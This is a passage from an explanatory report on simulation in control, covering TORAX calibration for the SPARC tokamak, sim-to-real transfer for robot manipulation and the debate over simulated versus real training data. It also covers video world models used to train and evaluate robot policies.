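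TORAX is fast, but its inputs can still be wrong. The user has to choose the magnetic geometry, the heating, the conditions at the boundary and the model of how heat escapes, as *EurekaBench* (2026) describes. Citrin and colleagues found that TORAX agrees with an established simulator called RAPTOR, but this comparison can't reveal an error the two share. *TokaGrad* (2026) presents a newer simulator and notes that TORAX lacks that simulator's treatment of the transition to H-mode, a state in which plasma holds heat much better. It also warns that small inconsistencies in one part of such a simulator can substantially change the final simulated plasma.

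### A machine with no shots to learn from

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is using TORAX to prepare for SPARC, a compact tokamak meant to produce more fusion power than is needed to sustain the plasma. Axios reported in October 2025, in *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup*, that SPARC would be fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027. Net energy was still a goal in August 2026, when Shankland set out the company's case for reaching it in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*.

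According to Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025), the partners plan to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC starts, to find the settings that produce the most power within the machine's limits. They are also training policies to move the exhaust heat along the wall so it doesn't concentrate in one place.

Much of what a magnetic simulator needs is available before a tokamak runs. The design specifies the coils' positions and electrical properties, and Degrave and colleagues note that all present tokamaks obey the equations their method relies on. They expect the method to work on other tokamaks and to help evaluate designs before construction. But for TCV, the simulator's sensor noise, delays and ranges for pressure and resistance all came from recorded data. A new machine has no such records, and its power supplies may have their own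 faults.

For SPARC, Google DeepMind plans to calibrate TORAX with data from other tokamaks and with more detailed simulations. This calibration helps where the physics is similar, but SPARC is meant to reach conditions those tokamaks have not. Engineers can allow for the uncertainty by training over a wider range of simulated conditions, and they can practise forecasting on existing machines. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues used a learned model to plan safe plasma shutdowns and made their predictions before running the shots.

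The first real shots will therefore be especially valuable for calibration, and Google DeepMind expects to adapt its plans afterward. Until then, a learned policy needs a backup. Degrave and colleagues say that their policies can't be guaranteed to prevent disruptions, so a machine that can't tolerate them should have a simpler controller or an automatic shutdown in reserve. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that the protection system take over if the plasma leaves the range of conditions the policy trained on.

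## Robots that handle objects, and the dispute over simulated training data

When a robot arm picks up hammers, shirts and jugs in a kitchen or warehouse, most of the uncertainty comes from the objects and the small areas where its fingers touch them. Researchers disagree about whether simulated practice can make such robots reliable or whether the robots have to learn mainly from real objects.

### How a simulated hold becomes a real drop

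Suppose two fingers hold a half-kilogram jar by its sides. Gravity pulls it down with a force of about 4.9 newtons, and only friction keeps it up. By the standard rule, friction at each finger can resist a force of at most μN, where N is how hard the finger squeezes and μ is the friction coefficient of the two surfaces. The jar stays up if

2μN ≥ weight

If the simulator sets the friction coefficient μ to 0.6, a squeeze of about 4.1 newtons is enough to hold the jar. A policy trained to grip gently might use 4.5 newtons, a margin of 10%. But if the real μ is 0.5, holding the jar takes 4.9 newtons, so it slips. Friction usually drops once surfaces start sliding, and if μ falls to 0.4, the jar slides past a fingertip 3 cm high in about 0.15 seconds.

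A walking robot that misjudges a step can often recover at the next one, but a robot that grips a jar too loosely drops it. Squeezing much harder would work for a jar but not for a ripe tomato, because the force needed to stop the tomato slipping may be close to the force that crushes it.

Measuring μ would fix this error, but simulators also simplify the contact itself. Aljalbout and colleagues list point contacts, simplified friction limits and artificial springs as common shortcuts. A real fingertip flattens against the jar, and the flattened patch resists twisting. Two point contacts can't resist rotation around the line between them, so a jar held off-centre swings in simulation even though real fingers might keep it level.

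The friction limit is also the same in every direction along a surface, so the allowed forces lie within a circle. Simulators often replace the circle with a polygon, which is easier to compute. With a square drawn inside the circle, the simulated grip is up to 29% too weak in some directions. Other simulators let objects sink into each other slightly and push them apart with a stiff spring. Making the spring 100 times stiffer is more realistic but requires time steps about ten times shorter. These shortcuts can produce forces that don't exist in reality and shake a firm grasp loose, so a policy may learn to avoid good grasps as well as to trust bad ones.

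Hammering, folding and pouring are harder still. A half-kilogram hammer head that hits a nail at 5 metres per second and stops within a millisecond exerts an average force of 2,500 newtons. If the simulator advances 2 milliseconds at a time, the impact fits inside one step, and the simulated jolt to the robot's grip depends on the simulator's approximations. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a shirt modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500. Its motion also depends on how the cloth bends and rubs against itself. Liquids can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start of a pour lead to different splashes, which even a perfect model couldn't reproduce exactly. A robot can still pour by watching the level rise, if it doesn't rely on the details of the simulated splash.

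### Assembly, pushing and mixed training

Assembly has transferred fairly well from simulation, even though it involves constant contact. In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) trained policies to fit pairs of parts together. In simulation, specialised policies succeeded at least 80% of the time on 80 different assemblies, and a single general policy did so on 20. The policies they tried on a real arm, without further training, did about as well as in simulation or better. It probably helps that machine parts are rigid and come with exact design files.

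Household objects don't come with design files, so researchers have to reconstruct their shapes. In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a real-to-sim-to-real method to push a T-shaped block and a hammer across a table. They filmed an object, turned the video into a 3D shape and trained a policy in simulation. The video couldn't show the object's centre of mass, which determines how it turns when pushed, so the policy took an estimate of it as an input. GPT-5 estimated it from photographs, and ten small neural networks estimated it from how the object had just moved.

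Each source also gave its uncertainty σ, and the robot combined the estimates using weights of 1/σ². If GPT-5 places the centre of mass 2 cm above the middle with σ = 2 cm, and the recent pushes suggest 5 cm with σ = 1 cm, the combined estimate is (2/4 + 5/1)/(1/4 + 1/1) = 4.4 cm. When the robot has barely touched the object, the networks' estimates have a large σ, so the estimate from the photographs gets more weight.

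With a metal weight at the bottom of the T, this method succeeded in 100% of real attempts, compared with 79% for ordinary domain randomization. With the weight at the top, which was harder, the rates were 57% and 23%. The robot also pushed the hammer to its target 15% faster on average. As in the pendulum experiment, domain randomization produced a single compromise behaviour.

Many robot models now learn mainly from demonstrations. In 2023, Google researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations, as Williams recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026). This produced a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A policy can also learn from real and simulated demonstrations together, which is called mixed training or co-training. Maddukuri,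 Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, found that adding simulated data improved performance on real robots by an average of 38%, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones.

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing from Pixels* (2025), Wei, Agarwal and colleagues tested more than 40 policies on one pushing task in over 800 real trials. Simulated data helped most when there were few real demonstrations. Adding more simulated data helped further up to a ceiling, and raising that ceiling took more real data. The results also suggest that accurate physics matters more than realistic images for pushing.

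In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*, Kim, Saito and colleagues leave a model trained on demonstrations unchanged and use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a second policy that corrects the model's actions. The corrections help when small errors take the robot into positions that the demonstrations barely covered. The second policy uses information about the objects instead of raw images, and it works on the real robot without further training.

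### What World Labs says about SceniX

The most ambitious statements about real-to-sim-to-real come from a company. SceniX, which builds simulations of real robot tasks, joined World Labs in July 2026. According to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), its system works as follows:

1. It records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task.
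2. It reconstructs these as an interactive simulation and compares that with reality. In one check, a real and a simulated two-armed robot packed a box using the same fixed sequence of movements, and the objects moved in closely matching ways.
3. It creates thousands of variations with different lighting, clutter, camera positions, object arrangements and physical properties.
4. Policies train and take tests in these variations before they run on the real robot.

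World Labs says robots have learned complex tasks this way with no real-world training data and then worked reliably for hours. It also says simulated tests predict which policies will do better on hardware and where they will fail. If so, the system would save training and testing time.

However, "no real-world training data" applies only to the policy, because building the simulation requires real recordings and demonstrations. World Labs also describes this as the first time policies trained entirely in simulation have transferred directly across diverse robots and tasks. OpenAI's hand and the walking robots had already shown direct transfer, so the advance would be the range of tasks. Hours of operation are also a weaker measure of reliability than a success rate, because a robot that fails one attempt in ten can still run all day.

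### Vedder's case for simulated practice

Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, thinks this is roughly where the field is going. In his November 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he expects robot models to develop the way language models did. Language models first learned by imitating text from the web, then by imitating better examples that companies paid people to write. Since 2024 they have also practised on problems such as maths and coding through reinforcement learning, which now uses most of their training compute.

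According to Vedder, practice solved problems caused by imitation. A model that only observes gets no feedback on its own actions, and it learns to guess confidently because a confident guess often resembles the right answer. Robot models are now somewhere between the first two stages and are similarly unreliable. To fix this, people usually correct the robot when it goes wrong and add the corrections to its training data. Vedder considers it untenable to do this for every new task, and proposes that robots instead practise in conventional simulators based on the equations of physics, with scenes reconstructed from real ones.

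Simulated practice also lets a robot become better than its teacher, an advantage over demonstrations. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that simulated data can show superhuman performance on hard tasks. Simulated data can also include readings such as joint angles, which people can't record when they demonstrate a task with a hand-held gripper.

The comparison with language models has a weakness, though, because a simulated object only approximates a real one. A program that passes its tests in training will usually run the same way elsewhere, but a policy trained on a simulated jar may get better at handling that jar without getting better at handling a real one.

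### Levine, Goldberg and Brooks

Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that this problem gets worse as models improve. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Physical Intelligence, which he co-founded, aims to build models that could control any robot to perform any task. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares substitutes for real robot data to a spork, which is neither a good spoon nor a good fork. The substitutes include simulation, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers.

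Substitute data helps when the behaviour in it would also work on the real robot and the model treats the substitute setting and the real one as equivalent. But a more capable model is better at telling them apart, so less of what it learns in one carries over to the other. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this also hides information it could have used. Levine therefore accepts substitute data as a supplement to real data but not a replacement.

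Wei and colleagues' pushing experiments support only part of this. Their best policies learned to distinguish simulated images from real ones, yet still benefited from the simulated data. Telling the two apart may even have helped, because a policy that can identify its setting can adjust its actions to it. But Wei and colleagues also found a ceiling, as one would expect from Levine's conclusion. One of Levine's readers made a related objection to the essay's comparison with tennis, noting that players develop most of their skill in drills, so what matters is how much real play they need on top.

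Ken Goldberg, also at Berkeley, is more concerned with how to get enough real data. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 120,000 years to read 20 trillion tokens. In a 2025 essay in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg put the gap between language and robot data at about 100,000 years. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they earn money. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of experience in a decade.

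There are plenty of jobs for such robots. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, describes work in warehouses and food plants where the robot stays in one place but the packages, groceries or cables vary. But these robots only record the jobs they can already do, so a parcel sorter could run indefinitely without producing any data on folding shirts.

Rodney Brooks, who warned about simulated robots in 1992, now doubts that either approach is collecting the right data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match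 and feel the forces in her muscles.

Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to record and process them. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. He mainly criticizes companies that train humanoids on video, but his objection also applies to much teleoperation, where the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. A simulator can at least calculate contact forces, although it uses the same simplified contact models that cause grasps to fail. Work on robot hands by Zhao, Li and colleagues suggests that simulated touch can still be useful.

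### Practice on real robots

Physical Intelligence wants robots to practise too, but on real hardware. In November 2025, it presented a training method called Recap, which starts with a model trained on demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task by itself, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. A second network learns to predict how far the robot is from completing the task at each moment. Recap labels an action as good if it brings the robot closer to completion than expected, and as bad otherwise. The model trains on both kinds of action, and engineers then prompt it to produce good ones.

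Physical Intelligence measures throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The company also reports that a robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and that another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

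Doubling the throughput of a policy that finishes 20 drinks an hour produces 20 more drinks an hour from the same machine. A buyer can't tell from this how often the robot still needs help, since halving a 20% failure rate leaves 10%. But the gains come from real cups, coffee and cloth, so there is no further loss from sim-to-real transfer.

Levine continued in this direction in a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, where he discussed how robots can use their own experience to improve on the job. He also spoke about choosing useful experience on the podcast Automated, borrowing from child psychology the "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can manage with help. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues chose terrain for their walking robot on a similar principle, but in simulation they could create new terrain whenever they needed it.

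One compromise is to train in simulation first and use real data only to correct the physics. Applied AI Digest (2026) describes SimDist, a system that learns a world model in simulation. On the real robot, it updates only the part that predicts what happens next and keeps what it has learned about which situations are good. SimDist performed twice as well as standard methods that continue reinforcement learning on the robot.

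### Building a scene or practising in it

Vedder's plan depends partly on whether building a simulation takes less work than practising on the real robot. If a scene takes B hours of human time to build and each real attempt takes c, the simulation starts to save time after about B/c attempts. In the *Real2Sem2Real* experiments, a teleoperated demonstration took 48 seconds. At that rate, a scene that takes an engineer two working days to build has to replace 1,200 demonstrations before it saves time. A scene that takes one minute of human time, as in those experiments, saves time after two demonstrations.

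This assumes that a simulated attempt is as useful as a real one. If it is only a tenth as useful, the robot needs ten times as many, which hardly matters when simulated attempts are so easy to run. But more attempts can't overcome a ceiling like the one Wei and colleagues found.

Lorica points out that building a simulation that captures the properties on which success depends is labour-intensive. AI models now do some of this work. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a researcher who gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recordings of a real robot from several cameras and data on its movements. Astra calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and set the physical parameters, producing a simulation that could replay the robot's actions and model contact. Williams expects researchers to use Astra widely for building simulations and generating training data, even if it never controls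 their robots.

Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators have gone further by having AI coding agents set up the simulations and write the rewards, without any demonstrations. One of their tasks is dropping a syringe into a disposal box. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, objects that this replaces a shortage of data with a problem of testing and transfer. The robot learns to succeed under the agent's assumptions about friction and sensor noise, and only tests on the real robot can show whether those assumptions were right.

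The 2026 evidence therefore supports Vedder on the cost of building scenes, at least for their shape and appearance. Friction and weight are harder to estimate from video, and Wang and colleagues' robot had to push the object to improve its estimate. Practice on hardware is also getting cheaper. A robot that makes coffee for 13 hours needs little human time per cup, and the coffee can be sold. But the robot must already be good enough to work unsupervised, whereas a simulated robot can practise while it is still incompetent without breaking anything.

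### Reliability on new objects

Training a robot in a simulation of one kitchen counter is of limited use if the robot then fails with an unfamiliar mug. Simulated training already worked well in 2017 for picking up rigid objects. Mahler, Liang, Goldberg and colleagues trained a network, *Dex-Net 2.0*, on 6.7 million computer-generated examples of grasps. In a test with 40 new household objects, 68 of the 69 grasps it rated as secure succeeded. But the network only had to choose where to grip, and it could skip any grasp it didn't rate as secure, an option a robot doesn't have when it must pour from a jug.

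Results are more mixed for other kinds of handling. Wang and colleagues' method more than doubled the success rate with a top-heavy block but still failed 43% of the time. The ceiling Wei and colleagues found suggests that more simulated practice eventually stops helping, even on a single task. Timothy Lee (2026) writes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and transferred the policy unchanged, but that the same approach works less well for many other tasks.

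The case for real practice isn't settled either. Folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home is a demanding test, but the robot had already practised on cloth. Neither side has yet shown that practice on one set of tasks makes a robot reliable on a very different set. A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting model and the same amount of human time, then test them on the same unfamiliar objects. The results from Physical Intelligence and World Labs can't be compared this way because the companies use different robots, tasks and measures of success.

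### General models that control robots

In September 2026, a third possibility appeared, in which the robot doesn't practise the task at all. GPT-6 Astra can look through a robot's cameras and specify where the gripper should go. It briefly led a robot-control benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of models built for robots. Several groups have since tested general models on real arms:

| Controller | Task | Result |
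|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Put a red block in a bowl | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, guided by cameras | Select the right object | 90% |
| Conventional control software | Select the right object | 30% |
| Programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 | Eight tasks with a two-armed robot | 221 of 240 |

Huxiu reports the block and puzzle results. They fit the mechanics of contact, because a bowl tolerates an error of several centimetres, while a puzzle piece can jam if slightly tilted. The object-selection results come from *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), which reports a cost of about $5 per attempt with Astra. When Astra could choose only from prepared movements described in words, it succeeded 25% of the time, even on an easier test.

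Speed is a bigger obstacle than price for many tasks. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds to plan a movement, so it can't react when something starts to slip. A model can avoid these pauses by writing a program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes tests in which the robot ran each task 30 times without any contact with the model. Another option is to combine a general model with a specialised one. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026), Astra working with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo's gripper tasks.

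General models also make mistakes that a little practice might prevent. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four general models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than a specialised policy at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it once told to use the handles.

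These models may have been trained on robot data, so their results don't show that robots can do without it. Huxiu describes GPT-6.2 Astra as working without special robot training, whereas Vedder says that its pretraining included teleoperation recordings and first-person video of people. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, offers indirect evidence about the newer models in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It found that the robot skill of most language models closely follows their coding skill, but Astra, released in November, scores 382 points above that trend, which corresponds to about nine times the expected odds of beating a rival. Playground suspects that the leading developers now train their models specifically for robots. If so, the results support large-scale imitation, which Vedder and Levine both want, but don't settle where robots should practise afterwards.

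Robots need less and less practice in a particular scene to do simple picking and placing. They are also improving quickly at precise work. Playground measured no progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading model's odds of success over the next three months. The best general model still finishes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks in a test with real robots, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground projects that the success rate could rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, or to about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years.

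## World models learned from video as simulators for robots

Engineers building a conventional simulation of a kitchen counter have to reconstruct every object and estimate its weight and friction. A world model does not need either step because it learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning. In 2019, Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model from its own experience and then trains its policy on the model's predictions. The DayDreamer project ran it on real robots in 2022, and a four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in about an hour without any other simulator. Dreamer's policy acts on compressed predictions, which don't have to be decoded into images. Many newer world models for robot arms produce full video, so any policy that takes camera images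 can run in them.

### From one frame to the next

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, describe a world model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. It works as follows:

1. An encoder network compresses the camera image. At 128 by 128 pixels, a colour image consists of 49,152 numbers, which the encoder reduces to a compact grid.
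2. A second network receives the last few compressed frames, the robot's actions and a grid of random noise. It turns the noise into the next compressed frame.
3. A decoder network turns that frame back into an image, and the person or policy controlling the robot uses the image to choose the next action.
4. The model adds the predicted frame to its history, drops the oldest one and repeats the process.

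Starting from noise lets the network handle events with more than one possible outcome. Suppose a dropped rope falls to the left half the time and to the right otherwise. A network that must give a single answer with the smallest average error would draw a faint rope on both sides. A network that starts from random noise can draw a solid rope on the left in one run and on the right in another. Most video generators remove the noise in many small steps, which is slow. Wang and colleagues used a consistency model, which needs only a few steps, and reached 15 frames per second.

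How the network receives the action also matters. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of feeding the action into the same video model. With cross-attention, a common way to feed text into a video generator, the arm followed its intended path hardly better than with no action at all, and both versions scored about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing the gripper's planned position as an image and feeding it in alongside the video, pixel for pixel, raised the score to 0.35.

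### How the errors accumulate

In training, the network usually predicts each frame from real ones, but in use it predicts from its own earlier predictions. If it draws the gripper 3 mm too far to the left, the next prediction starts with the gripper in the wrong place. That may be enough for the gripper to miss a cup's handle, and from then on the model predicts what happens next in a different scene. A real robot's cameras would show the policy where the cup is, but a world model running by itself gets no new information from the real scene.

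Small error rates compound over a whole task. Ma and colleagues built each simulated episode from about 20 to 30 short segments, each starting where the previous one ended. If every segment had a 3% chance of losing track of an object, only 47% of 25-segment episodes would stay correct to the end.

They also compared generated video with real recordings over 40 seconds. The typical pixel error of a model called SVD rose from about 20% of the full brightness range in the first 8 seconds to about 45% in the last 8, when the picture was largely meaningless. The error of another model, Wan 2.1, rose from 19% to 21%. With a memory that permanently stored the first frame and kept a summary of later ones, its error rose from 10% to 13%.

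Wang and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They added a little noise to the past frames during training, so the network learned to predict from a slightly wrong history. Their model then ran for more than ten minutes without the picture breaking down. But a stable picture can still show the wrong events, and they measured accuracy over only 19 seconds. Over that time, the model's average squared pixel error was less than half that of the best of four other models.

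### Policies trained on generated demonstrations

Wang and colleagues built a separate model for each of six real tasks, including grasping a mug, threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. For each task, one person spent about six hours recording around 600 episodes of play, in which the robot interacted with the objects without having to complete the task. Each episode lasted 20 seconds, so the six hours produced a little over three hours of movement. Training each model took another 18 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

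A person then gave demonstrations inside the world model, such as grasping a mug, by moving a hand-held controller or pressing keys while watching the generated video. The researchers trained policies on 100 demonstrations that were all generated, all real or a mixture, and tested the policies on real tasks. The scores include partial credit, for example for each clip the rope passed through.

| Policy | Score after 100 generated demonstrations | Score after 100 real demonstrations |
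|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Each policy had only ten real trials per task, so the differences for Diffusion Policy and ACT could easily be chance. The difference for π0.5 is probably not chance, because it is much larger and the policy's score generally rose as the share of real demonstrations increased. Diffusion Policy and ACT are fairly small networks, whereas π0.5 is a large model already trained on data from many robots. The π0.5 result would fit Levine's argument that substitute data helps more capable models less, but this experiment didn't test that explanation.

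The generated demonstrations saved less work than these scores suggest. A person still had to perform each one in real time, although nobody had to put the mug back afterwards. The robot also had to record the play data first. At the pace of those recordings, 100 real demonstrations would take about an hour, so the world model needed roughly six times as much robot time as the demonstrations it replaced. It would start to save robot time after about 600 generated demonstrations of the same task, or sooner if it also replaced test trials.

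There is some evidence that additional generated demonstrations remain useful. In a separate test that used a conventional simulator in place of the real world, policies improved at about the same rate whether the demonstrations came from the world model or the simulator, as their number rose from 5 to 100. But that world model had been trained on 10,000 episodes instead of 600.

Wang and colleagues' model is also slow compared with conventional simulators. The recordings contain ten steps per second, so a model that generates 15 frames per second runs at most 1.5 times as fast as the real robot. Rudin and colleagues' simulator ran 4,096 walking robots at about real-time speed on one graphics processor, though it didn't have to produce camera images. Reinforcement learning that needs years of practice would therefore be slow in a video model. Such a model is better suited to demonstrations,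 which people can only give in real time anyway.

### Comparing policies inside the model

A fast way to test policies would be valuable even if training still required real data. Ma and colleagues cite the robot model OpenVLA, whose 2,500 test rollouts took 100 hours of human time, or 2.4 minutes each.

Wang and colleagues tested fully and partly trained policies from 20 starting positions per task, on the real robot and in the world model. On four tasks, the correlation between a policy's real and simulated scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. They conclude that if one policy does much better than another in the world model, it will probably do better on the robot too.

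Two features of the test made a high correlation easier to achieve. The starting positions came from the same range as the model's training data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would simulate unfamiliar mugs or tables. The test also included partly trained policies, which widened the spread of scores, and it is easier to distinguish a poor policy from a good one than to rank two good ones. On three of the four tasks, the simulated scores were slightly too high.

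### When the gripper misses

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) examined whether world models also predict a robot's failures. The researchers recorded 335 real episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. People controlled the robots or used their own hands in 275 of these, and a policy controlled the robot in the other 60. The human-operated episodes lasted about two minutes each and contained several attempts, about 40% of which failed. The researchers gave seven world models an episode's first image and recorded actions, then compared the generated videos with the real recording.

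In one example, the gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up. In another, the arm in the video moves almost exactly as the real one did, but a drawer that the real robot closed stays open.

The models predicted the robot much better than the objects it touched. In the first 30 seconds, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object. IRASim, an older model, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models had this weakness. The recorded actions largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's movement depends on contact, which is also the hardest thing to model in conventional simulators.

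Duan and colleagues also scored whether each attempt ended in the right physical state, for example with the cup in the gripper or the towel on the rack. On AgiBot's G2 robot, the scores out of 100 for human-operated episodes were:

| World model | First 30 seconds | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
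| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 |

A short test can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On a combined score that includes position and appearance, Cosmos 3 came second to GE-Sim 2.0 for the first minute, but IRASim had overtaken Cosmos 3 by the 70-second mark.

GE-Sim 2.0 gives the network the robot's pose as an image, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding about how to supply actions. But it had also trained on an earlier version of the same robot, and on a different robot its lead over the next-best model in the combined score shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8.

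### Why recordings of success produce optimistic models

These scores cover every kind of wrong outcome, so they don't show how often a model predicts success for a grasp that missed. There is good reason to expect this error, though. O'Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, points out that models trained on demonstrations learn to predict success. People record demonstrations to show a robot how to do a task, so the data contains few failures.

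Suppose that in the training recordings, the fruit rises 98% of the time when a gripper closes near it. If the image is too coarse to show whether the fingers have reached the fruit, a model that always predicts success is right 98% of the time. Policies that miss 10% and 40% of their grasps would then both appear nearly perfect in the model.

A better model might recognise some of the misses. If a policy's real success rate is s, and the model reproduces a share q of its failures while getting every success right, then

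simulated success rate = 1 − q(1 − s)

With q = 0.5, the model shows half of all real failures as successes, so a policy that succeeds 60% of the time in reality scores 80% in the model, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 95%. The model ranks the two policies correctly but shrinks the difference between them from 30 points to 15. If q is the same for every policy, the simulated and real scores lie on a straight line, so their correlation across policies is 1. A high correlation like the one Wang and colleagues report therefore doesn't rule out a bias this large, although the bias they observed was slight.

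Training a policy in an optimistic model would do more harm than testing it there. Reinforcement learning would reward the policy whenever the gripper closed near the fruit, so training would not push it to learn a proper grasp.

One remedy is to train on recorded failures. Duan and colleagues collected 1,779 training episodes for the G2, each about a minute long, and around 20% of the attempts failed or went badly. The models in the table were trained on this data but still got many outcomes wrong, so either they needed more failures or failures alone aren't enough. Wang and colleagues' play recordings may also have helped because they weren't limited to successful attempts. But recording each failure takes time on a real robot, and a person's failures may not resemble a policy's. Duan and colleagues noticed that the policy hesitated, jittered and corrected itself in ways that human operators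 did not.

### Google's test of Gemini Robotics policies

World models don't always overestimate how well a policy performs. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Veo 2, a Google video generator trained on a very large collection of videos. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras, given the robot's planned poses. They then ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each 8-second rollout succeeded.

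Veo ranked the eight versions well, and its scores had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But it underestimated success rates, whereas Wang and colleagues' models tended to overestimate them slightly. In Veo's videos, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else, and the researchers say contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate.

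They then tested the policies in unfamiliar scenes, which conventional simulators can represent only after someone has built models of the new objects. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to a photograph of the table, and Veo generated the video from there. Veo correctly predicted that the strongest policy would be affected least by extra toys, more by a changed background, and most by an unfamiliar object to pick up. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this compares one policy under different conditions and does not measure how well Veo ranks policies. The generated videos also showed why many attempts failed. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana.

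The same method can find dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. This use doesn't require accurate success rates, because a single real trial can often confirm a suspected hazard. A false alarm wastes little effort, but the method can miss dangers that the video model fails to depict.

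The team ran more than 1,600 real trials to check Veo's predictions. Many were needed only to show that the method works, but an untested task or robot would require a new check.

### Realistic video and correct outcomes

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, WMBench, measures which properties of generated video matter for testing policies. It contains 2,989 real trajectories from eight tasks, about half from people and half from policies, including failures. More than 100 teams submitted world models to a related competition. The researchers sampled 324,000 video segments from these models and joined them into full episodes, in which a policy reacted to each predicted image. People then graded each episode from 0 to 3. Episodes that succeeded or failed as in reality got a 2 or 3, and those with the opposite outcome got a 0 or 1.

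The researchers compared these grades with automatic measures of video quality. A measure of whether objects kept their appearance had a correlation of 0.88 with the grades. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, partly because a frozen video has a perfectly stable background but doesn't respond to the robot's actions. An AI model's ratings of whether the contact looked physically realistic weren't useful either, with a correlation of −0.11.

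These measures give only weak support to another of their findings, that general videos of physical events improve a world model for robots. Adding such videos to the robot recordings raised the average of seven quality measures, but nearly all of the gain came from the stability of surface textures, which correlated negatively with the human grades (−0.42). The average of the other six fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

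Grading so many videos by hand is slow, so Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to do it. Its grade matched the human grade for 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one grade for over 99%. The 88% figure matters more, because being off by one grade can mean confusing a wrong outcome (grade 1) with a right one (grade 2).

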